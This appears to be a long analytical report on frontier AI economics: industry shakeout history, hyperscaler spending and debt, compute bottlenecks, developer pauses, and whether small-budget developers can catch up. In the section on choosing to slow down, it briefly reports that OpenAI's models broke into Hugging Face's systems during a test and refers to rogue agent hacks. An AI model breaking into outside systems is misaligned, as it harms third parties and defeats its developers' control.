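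The number of American laser producers fell from 172 in 1996 to 87 in 2007 (Buenstorf and Heinisch, 2018). Worldwide laser sales grew by 20% a year during this shakeout, up from 17% a year in the two decades before it. Spectra-Physics and Coherent, two of the earliest producers of solid-state lasers, led the patenting of wavelength conversion.

### IBM and the personal computer

In the 1960s, IBM had about 70% of the market for mainframes, the large computers used by big organisations. Journalists called its seven American rivals the seven dwarfs. Several tried to match IBM's products directly. RCA designed its machines to run programs written for System/360, the mainframe family IBM introduced in 1964, but gave up in 1971 with a loss of almost half a billion dollars. General Electric had sold its computer business in 1970.

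Smaller computers reached customers that IBM had mostly ignored. IBM's cheapest System/360 cost about $133,000 to buy. In 1965 Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) introduced a minicomputer, the PDP-8, for about $18,000. Laboratories and small factories could afford one, and by the late 1980s DEC was the second-largest computer company in the world. Apple and others brought the price of a usable machine down to about $1,300 in 1977.

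IBM launched its personal computer in August 1981 and quickly became a leading seller. To save time, it had bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and both companies were free to supply others. Compaq announced a compatible machine in 1982, and many more manufacturers followed. IBM lost $8 billion in 1993 and sold its personal-computer business to Lenovo in 2005.

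No competitor ever displaced IBM in mainframes. Amdahl, which had sold cheaper compatible machines since 1975, left that market in 2000, and IBM still dominates it. IBM's share of computing as a whole fell because most of the growth was outside mainframes. Antitrust law may have contributed to the decline. The government sued IBM in 1969 and pursued the case until 1982, and under that pressure IBM began selling its software separately from its hardware.

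Parts of the new markets later became concentrated. Almost anyone could assemble personal computers from standard parts, but by the late 1990s Microsoft supplied the operating system for more than 90% of them and Intel supplied most of the processors. DEC had beaten IBM with smaller machines but was slow to adapt to even smaller ones, and Compaq bought it in 1998.

### The most advanced chip factories

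In chip manufacturing, by contrast, the number of leading producers fell. In the early 2000s, about 26 companies could make logic chips, the kind that carry out calculations, with the most advanced process available. After 2018, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could. A factory for the most advanced chips cost between $1 billion and $2 billion around 2000 and about $20 billion two decades later.

Most of the others stayed in business but stopped trying to manufacture the most advanced chips. Texas Instruments decided in 2007 to rely on outside manufacturers for its most advanced digital chips. AMD moved its factories into a new company, GlobalFoundries, in 2009. IBM gave up chip manufacturing in 2015 and paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take its factories. GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's UMC abandoned the most advanced processes in 2018, but both still make large numbers of older kinds of chips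 for cars, phones and other products.

Worldwide chip sales roughly tripled between 2000 and 2024, while the cost of a leading factory rose more than tenfold. Under the simple entry formula based on Sutton's theory, those changes would reduce the number of firms by about half. The actual fall was much larger, perhaps because each generation of chips also required more research and because customers prefer the manufacturer with the best process.

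Meanwhile, chip use spread almost everywhere. The industry shipped more than a trillion semiconductor devices in 2021. It also became easier to start designing chips because TSMC, founded in 1987, makes only chips that other companies design. Its more than 500 customers include Nvidia. As a result, more companies could bring a new chip to market, even as fewer could manufacture the best ones.

The lead also shifted among the few chipmakers that remained. Intel had the most advanced manufacturing process for many years, but its next one was late, and TSMC overtook it around 2018.

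### How far AI fits the pattern

Frontier AI began with very few firms. The count of 272 car makers in 1909 included every company that made cars, regardless of quality, so the equivalent count for AI would include every company that trains a model. That count could rise and fall by hundreds without changing which firms are at the frontier. The number of advanced chip manufacturers is a closer comparison because firms must meet a standard that rises every few years to be counted.

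By late 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, but that standard is fixed, so the number of firms past it can keep growing while fewer can afford to build the best model. The count therefore doesn't show that frontier AI is in the entry stage of an industry life cycle. The car industry ended up with nine producers, three of them dominant, and frontier AI has been about as concentrated as that from the start.

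A shakeout at the AI frontier would therefore remove a few large firms instead of hundreds of small ones. If five equal developers became three, the HHI would rise from 2,000 to 3,333, whereas losing 160 small firms in the earlier example raised it by eight points.

Klepper's mechanism applies well to AI. An improvement that makes a model cheaper to run is worth more to a developer with more users, and fast copying would not remove that advantage as long as the leaders keep improving. But Klepper assumes that firms grow slowly and leave when they lose money. AI start-ups can raise billions of dollars and rent compute. xAI entered late and caught up quickly, which was much harder to do in tyres and televisions.

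Spin-offs have been important in AI too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Spin-offs like these depend on investors being willing to fund a small group of experienced researchers, so there would probably be fewer of them if a slowdown made investors more cautious.

The equipment theory gives no clear date for a shakeout in AI. Jovanovic and Tse calculate that equipment that improves by 10% a year lasts about 16 years if annual maintenance costs 5% of its purchase price. AI chips improve by about 30% a year, and with an interest rate of 7% the same equation gives them a life of eight to nine years. Many owners would then have to decide in the early 2030s whether to replace chips installed in 2025. But the price of AI output has fallen much faster than the price of computing. OpenAI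 cut the cost of generating text by 92% in under 20 months, or almost 80% a year, which is faster than the price of penicillin fell. Judging by the products in the table, a fall that fast could bring a shakeout within a few years.

General-purpose models make AI more like the laser industry after 1988 than before. Translation, speech recognition and image analysis used to be separate fields with their own specialists, but one large model can now do all three. Specialised fields could still support separate producers if general models perform poorly in them, as they might in some robotics or biology work.

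The history of computers suggests that today's leaders could also lose ground to a competitor that sells a much cheaper product, such as a small model that runs on a phone, to people who have little use for the best one. Frontier developers are better prepared for this than IBM was in 1965, because they already sell small versions of their models. But IBM entered the personal-computer market early and still lost it to companies that could buy the same parts. Developers of small models can likewise start from the same open-weight models, and phone owners have already paid for the chips that run them.

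## What could slow the AI race, and what could keep it going?

By early December 2026, neither spending on AI nor the supply of compute had visibly slowed. OpenAI and Anthropic had postponed some training, but only by weeks. The race could still slow if the hyperscalers ran short of money, or if their suppliers ran short of chips and electricity. It could also slow if the leading developers used up the world's spare compute or chose to hold back.

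### Spending so far

S&P, the credit-rating and financial-data company, predicted that the five hyperscalers would spend about $750 billion on capex in 2026, or 38% of their revenue, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. That is roughly 80% more than in 2025, compared with a recent average rise of 70% a year. Different ways of counting leases may explain part of the gap between those growth rates, but the forecast shows no sign of a slowdown.

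Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated capital spending (capex) by the five hyperscalers. CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* put the year's total at about $600 billion in November 2025, $620 billion in January and $750 billion after the companies' next results. In December, Fortune (2025) reported a forecast that capex would reach $632 billion in 2029, a figure the five companies were on course to pass three years early.

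Longer-term forecasts have risen too. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that stock analysts in August expected $5.3 trillion of capex from the five by 2030. On those estimates, the five would make up 52% of all S&P 500 capex in 2028, up from 30% in 2025. An update in December raised the total for 2026 to 2030 to $5.8 trillion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！* (2026).

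Yet the $5.8 trillion forecast implies that spending growth will slow. After the $750 billion for 2026, it leaves an average of about $1.26 trillion a year for the next four years. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) expects capex to pass $1.3 trillion by 2027, counting SpaceX as a sixth hyperscaler. Together, the two forecasts imply a big jump in 2027 and little growth after that. Given the forecasters' record, the flattening may reflect their caution more than the companies' plans.

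### Money

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Epoch AI fitted trends to the five companies' accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew by 23% a year and capital expenditure by 70%, so capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), this had begun by the second quarter.

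On Epoch AI's trends, Oracle's capital expenditure (capex) already exceeded its operating cash flow, and Amazon's was reaching that point in 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, would follow in early 2027, Meta later that year, and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. S&P Global Ratings is more pessimistic and expects negative free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) at all five companies in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

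A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. If it pays $50 billion for equipment that it expects to last five years, its cash falls by $50 billion at once, but its profit falls by only $10 billion a year. All five hyperscalers are still profitable. They need outside money because they are growing so quickly, and the amount they need would soon become very large if Epoch AI's trends in cash flow and capex continued.

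| Years after the lines cross | Operating cash flow | Capex | Share of capex needing other money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | 0% |
| 1 | $123 | $170 | 28% |
| 2 | $151 | $289 | 48% |
| 3 | $186 | $491 | 62% |

Investors might refuse to fund more than, for example, a third of capex. The companies would reach that limit in a little over a year, and capex could then grow only as fast as cash flow, at 23% a year. With chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, the companies' purchases of new compute would grow by about 60% a year instead of 120%. That would be a large slowdown, even though spending would still rise every year.

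The hyperscalers are already raising a lot of outside money. New debt rose from 9% of their capital spending in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the year to mid-2026, according to the data company FactSet (2026). American hyperscalers issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025. Alphabet also sold $84.75 billion of new shares in June 2026.

S&P Global describes four phases in earlier capital spending cycles. Companies build, then strain to keep building as financing gets more expensive, then overshoot, when new investment no longer earns more than it costs to finance, and then cut back while they absorb the capacity they have built. In its September report, S&P Global found that the AI boom's financing was not yet as fragile as that of the dot-com years. It said the main risk was the shift from cash to debt before returns have justified the spending.

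That move sped up in the autumn. After the October results, analysts added $189 billion to their capex forecasts for fiscal 2026 to 2028 but only $102 billion to their forecasts of operating cash flow. Between August and the December update, the forecast for the five companies' combined net debt (debt minus cash) in fiscal 2028 doubled, from $141 billion to $285 billion.

Even $285 billion is only about half of the $577 billion in operating cash flow that forecasters expected from the five in 2025, so on this measure they could borrow much more. But S&P Global notes that the usual measures of debt, such as net debt, may miss future payments that companies have committed to through leases and guarantees. Mark Habib, who covers digital infrastructure at S&P Global Ratings, warned in October that the hyperscalers may have more AI debt than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P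 Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*.

Oracle is an example of how lenders might slow the race. In July 2026, S&P Global Ratings cut Oracle's credit rating and said it had underestimated how much the company's AI business would need to invest. Oracle planned capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion for the fiscal year ending in May 2027, while the agency had expected $60 billion. The agency now forecasts a cash deficit of nearly $42 billion for that year, according to PPC Land. If lenders became more cautious, they would probably stop Oracle's expansion well before Microsoft's.

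The hyperscalers' finances also depend on two customers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have signed contracts for $2.5 trillion of future business, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for $998 billion, or about 40%. OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If investors stopped covering losses of that size, OpenAI would have to cut its purchases, and its suppliers would find it harder to borrow against the contracts.

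### Chips, electricity and construction time

A company with unlimited money would still have to wait for equipment and buildings. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes a developer to go from planning a compute project to using it, for investments of different sizes.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Less than $30 million | About 0 years |
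| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new factory for the most advanced chips | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time an expansion takes. Epoch AI argues that this slows growth because investors prefer to see the returns from each expansion before paying for the next. If a developer triples its compute with each expansion and each one takes a year, its compute triples every year. If each expansion takes two years, its compute grows by only about 70% a year.

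Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, whose compute was then worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

The assumption that investors will wait to see returns is weak. Anthropic has committed to compute capacity many years ahead, long before it can know the returns. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI expected lead times to slow down. Epoch AI also acknowledges that companies can shorten some lead times, for instance by applying for permits before they have the money, and that the delay might be only four months for each tenfold increase.

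Electricity supply may be harder to speed up. The largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI used the low end of that range because it expected AI companies to overcome some of the obstacles. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, which draws about 300 megawatts, in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion data centre, at more than 1,500 megawatts, has a lead time of four to five years and should be complete in late 2029 or 2030.

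Chip factories take the longest to expand. The machines for upgrading an existing factory take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and it takes most of another year to install them and get production running smoothly. TSMC made between one and two million H100s in 2024. A $300 billion investment by one developer might need tens or hundreds of millions of chips, more than existing factories could supply.

Supply was already tight in 2026. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, though they normally fall as newer chips arrive. Most of the unexpected increase in Oracle's capital spending came from more expensive components and new contracts. Memory, which has few suppliers, may be part of this.

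Shortages can slow the growth of compute without slowing spending. If chip prices rise by 30%, a company that spends 30% more gets no extra chips. In 2026, rising capex is therefore weaker evidence of growing compute than it was in earlier years.

### Using up the spare compute

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the AI industry because they started with a small share of its compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with a combined 20% share, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total triples. Their share therefore rises by a third each year and reaches 84% after five years.

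| Year | World compute | OpenAI and Anthropic | Their share | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80 |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 220 |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 580 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 1,420 |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 2,980 |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 3,820 |

In the sixth year, the two developers would need 81,920 units to quadruple their compute again, but the world would have only 72,900. Even if they took every chip in existence, their compute would grow by a factor of only 3.6. Once they held all the world's compute, they could grow only as fast as the total, which would triple each year.

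OpenAI and Anthropic would probably face rising prices well before they reached 84%. In the fifth year, everyone else's compute grows by just 28%, down from 175% in the first. Google and Meta would have to stop expanding the systems that choose advertisements, and thousands of other companies would have to do without new chips. Many of these companies would bid prices up before going without.

For the two companies to keep growing fourfold a year, the world's compute would have to grow fourfold a year too. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending would then have to more than double every year, even as chips improve. If it were $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of the world's economic output, it would reach at least $8 trillion in 2030. No industry could grow like that for long unless AI greatly accelerated the whole economy.

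The date depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates, for which there are only two years of good data. If OpenAI and Anthropic's compute grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, their share after five years would be 43% instead of 84%. But other developers also want more compute. The five largest frontier developers together already used at least 38% of the chips running at the end of 2025. If all five grew fourfold a year, they would need every chip in the world in a little over three years.

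This factor would slow the race only after the leading developers were using most of the world's compute. The slowdown would result from compute use becoming far more concentrated than it is now.

### Choosing to slow down

In the second half of 2026, developers began to delay their own work for safety reasons. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in August, after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. It then resumed part of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety. OpenAI's new monitoring system uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it checks, so safety work diverts some compute from other uses even when training continues.

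Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

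In the clearest case, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

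The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put these measures into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is probably small because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Staff can keep improving algorithms and existing models, and most of what they learn will also help the postponed model.

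A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to every new AI model. If a developer kept the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the model predicts that this would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

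Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He and the forecasters can both be right. Anthropic could lose its lead over OpenAI because of the delay, which matters a great deal to Anthropic, but the industry as a whole could still reach a given capability at about the same time.

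Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a developer gave something up by delaying or would have paused anyway. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between two training runs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that companies need predictable pacing that others can verify, rather than one-off decisions. A delay in training may not reduce spending either, because a developer can use the idle chips to serve customers or run experiments.

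### What slower compute would do to AI progress

If compute grew more slowly, AI models would probably improve more slowly too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated the size of this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

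In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and the quality of algorithms A. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the second equation, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. The growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. For that rate to hold steady, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

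More compute therefore helps twice, once in training and once through better algorithms. If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate g, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. The terms in front of g are constants, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Growth here means compound growth, so compute that used to quadruple every year would only double. The time horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven. Over 28 months, it would grow fourfold instead of 16-fold.

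Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family's developer used nearly the same algorithms for every model but different amounts of compute. A single value of γ, about 0.45, accounted for 95% of the variation after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers used their compute. The evidence is limited to two families, and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

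Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in September 2025, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks 50% of the time by 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that level in 2033, and it would reach 80% seven years later than on the old trend. More distant milestones are delayed more because models reach the nearer ones while compute is still growing quickly. If the levelling-off in the data is real, the delays would be longer, and week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

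These dates now look too pessimistic about the next few years, because OpenAI and Anthropic have greatly increased their spending plans since September 2025. A more basic problem is the assumption that compute, rather than the supply of researchers, limits research. This rules out AI speeding up its own development by doing the researchers' work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites AI's much faster progress since the summer as a reason to slow down. He says AI cannot yet build its own successor without human help but may be able to soon. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic had already warned in a June report, *When AI builds itself*, that this could be about two years away.

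Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version of the model in which researchers matter as well as compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, close to the 50% in the original model. But AI could increase the supply of research labour much faster than hiring does. They estimate that if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to keep progress at its old pace.

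The number of AI systems doing research might grow quickly for a while, since a developer can run many copies of one model. But every copy needs compute, and so does every experiment it designs. AI-assisted research could therefore partly offset a compute slowdown, though compute would still matter. The size of this effect depends on how much researchers can discover without larger experiments, which nobody has measured well.

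### Revenue and rivalry between states

Rising revenue makes a financial slowdown less likely. Anthropic's revenue passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and by the end of July its annual rate was above $65 billion, more than double the rate at the end of March. If revenue were $65 billion in the first year and only doubled each year after that, Anthropic would take in $975 billion over four years. That is more than all of its $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, although it would also have other costs.

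OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% from the first quarter to the second. That disappointed some investors, who compared it with Anthropic's growth, but at that rate OpenAI's revenue would still almost double in a year. One company growing too slowly to pay for what it has ordered is a bigger risk than demand for AI ceasing to grow.

Money from AI customers also reaches the hyperscalers. Epoch AI's projection extends the past growth of their operating cash flow, 23% a year, and does not predict how much their AI investments will add. If cash flow grew by 40% a year instead, they would need to fund 44% of capex from other sources after three years, rather than 62%. S&P Global Ratings generally assumes that revenue growth will speed up in 2028 while capex growth eases. The hyperscalers' ability to keep borrowing probably depends on whether this happens.

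Governments may also keep the race going. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first, and he rejects a complete halt partly for that reason. He estimates that American models lead Chinese models by no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A six-week delay across all American developers would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers kept going.

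A government that sees AI as a national security issue has reasons to support its developers, but it can also restrain them. In mid-2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An agreement on the pace of development would be much harder to reach, because each side would need proof that the other had slowed down.

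In its June report, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on missile treaties. It gave few details, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company meant it, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research first, as a sign of good faith, and then negotiate with China. They think making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would allow without a deal. If the talks fail, they want American developers to continue as slowly as they can without falling behind China.

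## In theory, can developers with small budgets catch up with the largest spenders?

A developer with a fixed budget can build a better model every year, because chips become cheaper and algorithms become more efficient. The largest spenders benefit from the same progress and also keep raising their budgets. In theory, the smaller developer eventually catches up on any measure of ability that has a ceiling, but usually not on measures without one. If the largest spenders stopped raising their budgets, the smaller developer would eventually stop falling further behind, but it would still be years behind unless it spent more.

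### Two effects of cheaper training

Training a program to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of this trend. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model.

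Suppose a model with some new ability costs $400 million to train today, and the cost falls by three-quarters every year. A company with $100 million can train such a model after one year, and a university laboratory with $1.6 million can do so after four. But by then, $400 million buys as much training as $102 billion would buy today, so the largest spender reaches each new ability first and the others get it later.

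This example holds every budget constant and gives everyone the same chips and algorithms. Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest developers have raised their spending much faster than others and keep some of their discoveries secret, which widens their lead. The lead narrows on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra money can no longer buy much of an advantage.

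### Diminishing returns and "meek" models

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, calculated what happens when the leader's budget keeps growing but each increase in compute helps less than the one before. They compared two developers that both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ calculations. The leader raises its spending every year, while the follower, which trains the "meek" models of the title, keeps its spending fixed.

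They measured quality by loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token in a text, so lower is better. Earlier research had found how loss falls as training compute, C, increases:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute removes the 1.7, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The rest shrinks more and more slowly.

| Training calculations | Loss above the minimum of 1.7 |
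|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.85 |
| 10²² | 0.42 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.20 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.10 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the remaining loss, so it lowers it by only about half as much as the previous increase did.

Gundlach and colleagues assume that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing and better algorithms make each calculation 2.8 times as effective. Both the leader and the follower get these gains, so the follower's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8) on a fixed budget. The compute that leading developers use has grown about fivefold a year, which means that, after accounting for cheaper hardware, their spending has grown 3.57-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4). The leader's effective compute therefore grows 14-fold a year (3.92 × 3.57).

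After t years, the difference between their losses is

gap = 0.85 × [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

The gap starts at zero because the budgets are equal. It widens as the leader pulls ahead, then narrows because the leader has little loss left to remove while the follower still has plenty. It is widest when both losses are falling at the same speed, which happens when 3.57^(0.155t) equals ln(14) ÷ ln(3.92), or 1.93. Solving for t gives

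t = ln(1.93) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

After ten years, the leader spends about $340 million on a model and the follower still spends $1,000, but the gap is only 0.09, less than half its peak of 0.20. If the exponent is 0.057, an older estimate, instead of 0.155, the gap peaks after about nine years.

A loss gap of 0.09 is hard to interpret, but Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which model predicts the text better. The number is about 2.65 divided by the gap, which gives 13 tokens when the gap peaks, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. The models become harder to tell apart, and a human reader would need much more text than an ideal observer. But 220 tokens is only a long paragraph, so the follower's model is still not equivalent after twenty years.

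People who only want to run a model catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the effective size of the model a user can run at a fixed price, such as one cent per million tokens, grows ninefold a year. Training compute normally increases with the square of model size, so this is like having 81 times the training compute each year. That is much faster than the leader's 14-fold growth, so the user can soon afford the best model available.

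The ninefold figure is based on falling prices, which may reflect competition as well as better technology. Users also need a developer that is willing to sell access to the model or publish it. Cheaper inference therefore spreads the use of frontier models without helping a small developer train one.

### If the leader stops raising its budget

Gundlach and colleagues also tried versions in which the growth of the leader's spending slowed or stopped after five years, and found little effect on the loss gap. The loss gap doesn't show how many years the follower is behind. The following calculation of that lag uses their growth rates but is not from their paper.

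The lag is the time since the leader had a model as good as the follower's current one. While the leader's budget is growing, the follower takes t years to reach the level the leader reached in 0.52t years, because 14^(0.52t) equals 3.92^t. The lag therefore grows by 0.48 years each year and reaches 2.4 years after five years.

Now suppose the leader stops raising its budget after T years. From then on, both developers improve at the same rate, 3.92-fold a year, but the leader still spends 3.57^T times as much. The follower needs enough years of shared progress to make up for that difference:

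final lag = T × ln(3.57) ÷ ln(1.4 × 2.8) ≈ 0.93T

The lag keeps increasing for some years after the leader's budget stops growing, because the follower is still working through the levels that the leader passed during that growth. If the leader's budget stops growing after five years, the lag levels off at 4.7 years, shortly before year ten.

| Year | Loss gap if the leader's budget keeps growing | Loss gap if it stops growing after year 5 | Lag if it keeps growing | Lag if it stops growing |
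|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 2.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.064 | 4.8 years | 4.7 years |
| 15 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 7.2 years | 4.7 years |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 9.6 years | 4.7 years |

By year 20, the slowdown has cut the lag in half, and after that the lag shrinks only if the follower spends more. The leader's budget is by then about 580 times the follower's, and each tenfold increase in the follower's budget cuts the lag by about 1.7 years. If the follower started doubling its spending every year, it would take about nine years to match the leader.

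Jayson Lynch, a co-author of the paper, told MIT Sloan, "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long." That fairly describes what happens to loss, but a customer choosing between today's best model and the equivalent of one from nearly five years ago may still see a significant difference.

The 0.93 in the formula depends on how fast each side improves. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives current growth rates of fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, at which the final lag would be about 1.0T and 0.8T respectively. Estimates of progress in algorithms vary much more. The halving times in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) suggest that the study behind the figure of 2.8 had a 95% range of roughly 1.8 to 6.3.

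Some later estimates are lower and others are higher. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to 50-fold. This estimate includes gains from better training data. MIRI, an AI safety research group, gives the highest estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The table shows what each estimate would mean if both developers shared all the progress.

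| Annual progress in algorithms | When the loss gap peaks | Final lag if the leader stops after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.8 years | 7.9 years |
| 2.8-fold | 3.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 2.4 years |
| 60-fold | 1.3 years | 1.4 years |

Faster shared progress helps the follower because it makes up for a difference in budgets sooner. A slowdown could hurt the follower if it also reduced the research that everyone uses. In the extreme case, if algorithms stopped improving when the leader's budget stopped growing and only hardware got better, the follower would end up almost 19 years behind.

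### Measures with and without a ceiling

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, July 2026) revisits the argument and shows that whether the follower catches up depends on how one measures ability. All three people who wrote the 2025 paper also co-wrote this one.

If a performance measure has a limit, the gap between small and large spenders always disappears eventually, because both keep improving toward that limit. Loss has one, and so does the percentage of questions a model answers correctly.

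If a measure has no ceiling, the gap closes if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (log log C), and otherwise persists or widens. Over time, the logarithm of the leader's effective compute approaches 1.93 times the logarithm of the follower's. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference of ln(1.93), or about 0.66, so the gap settles at a fixed size on a measure that grows like log log C. The proof assumes that the measure grows smoothly.

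Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log log C, which rises by only 0.69 when C goes from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ calculations. In practice, then, whether developers with small budgets can catch up depends on whether the measure has a ceiling.

The same improvement can look different on two measures. Fogelson and colleagues use METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, and assume that it keeps doubling every seven months. They start both developers at GPT-4 in March 2023 and assume that the follower moves along the same curve at 55% of the leader's speed, because it gets only the shared progress. Applying their assumptions gives these results:

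| Years from the start | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks | Leader's task length at 50% success | Follower's task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 89% | 56% | 11 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 8 | 99.8% | 92% | 1,300 hours | 18 hours |
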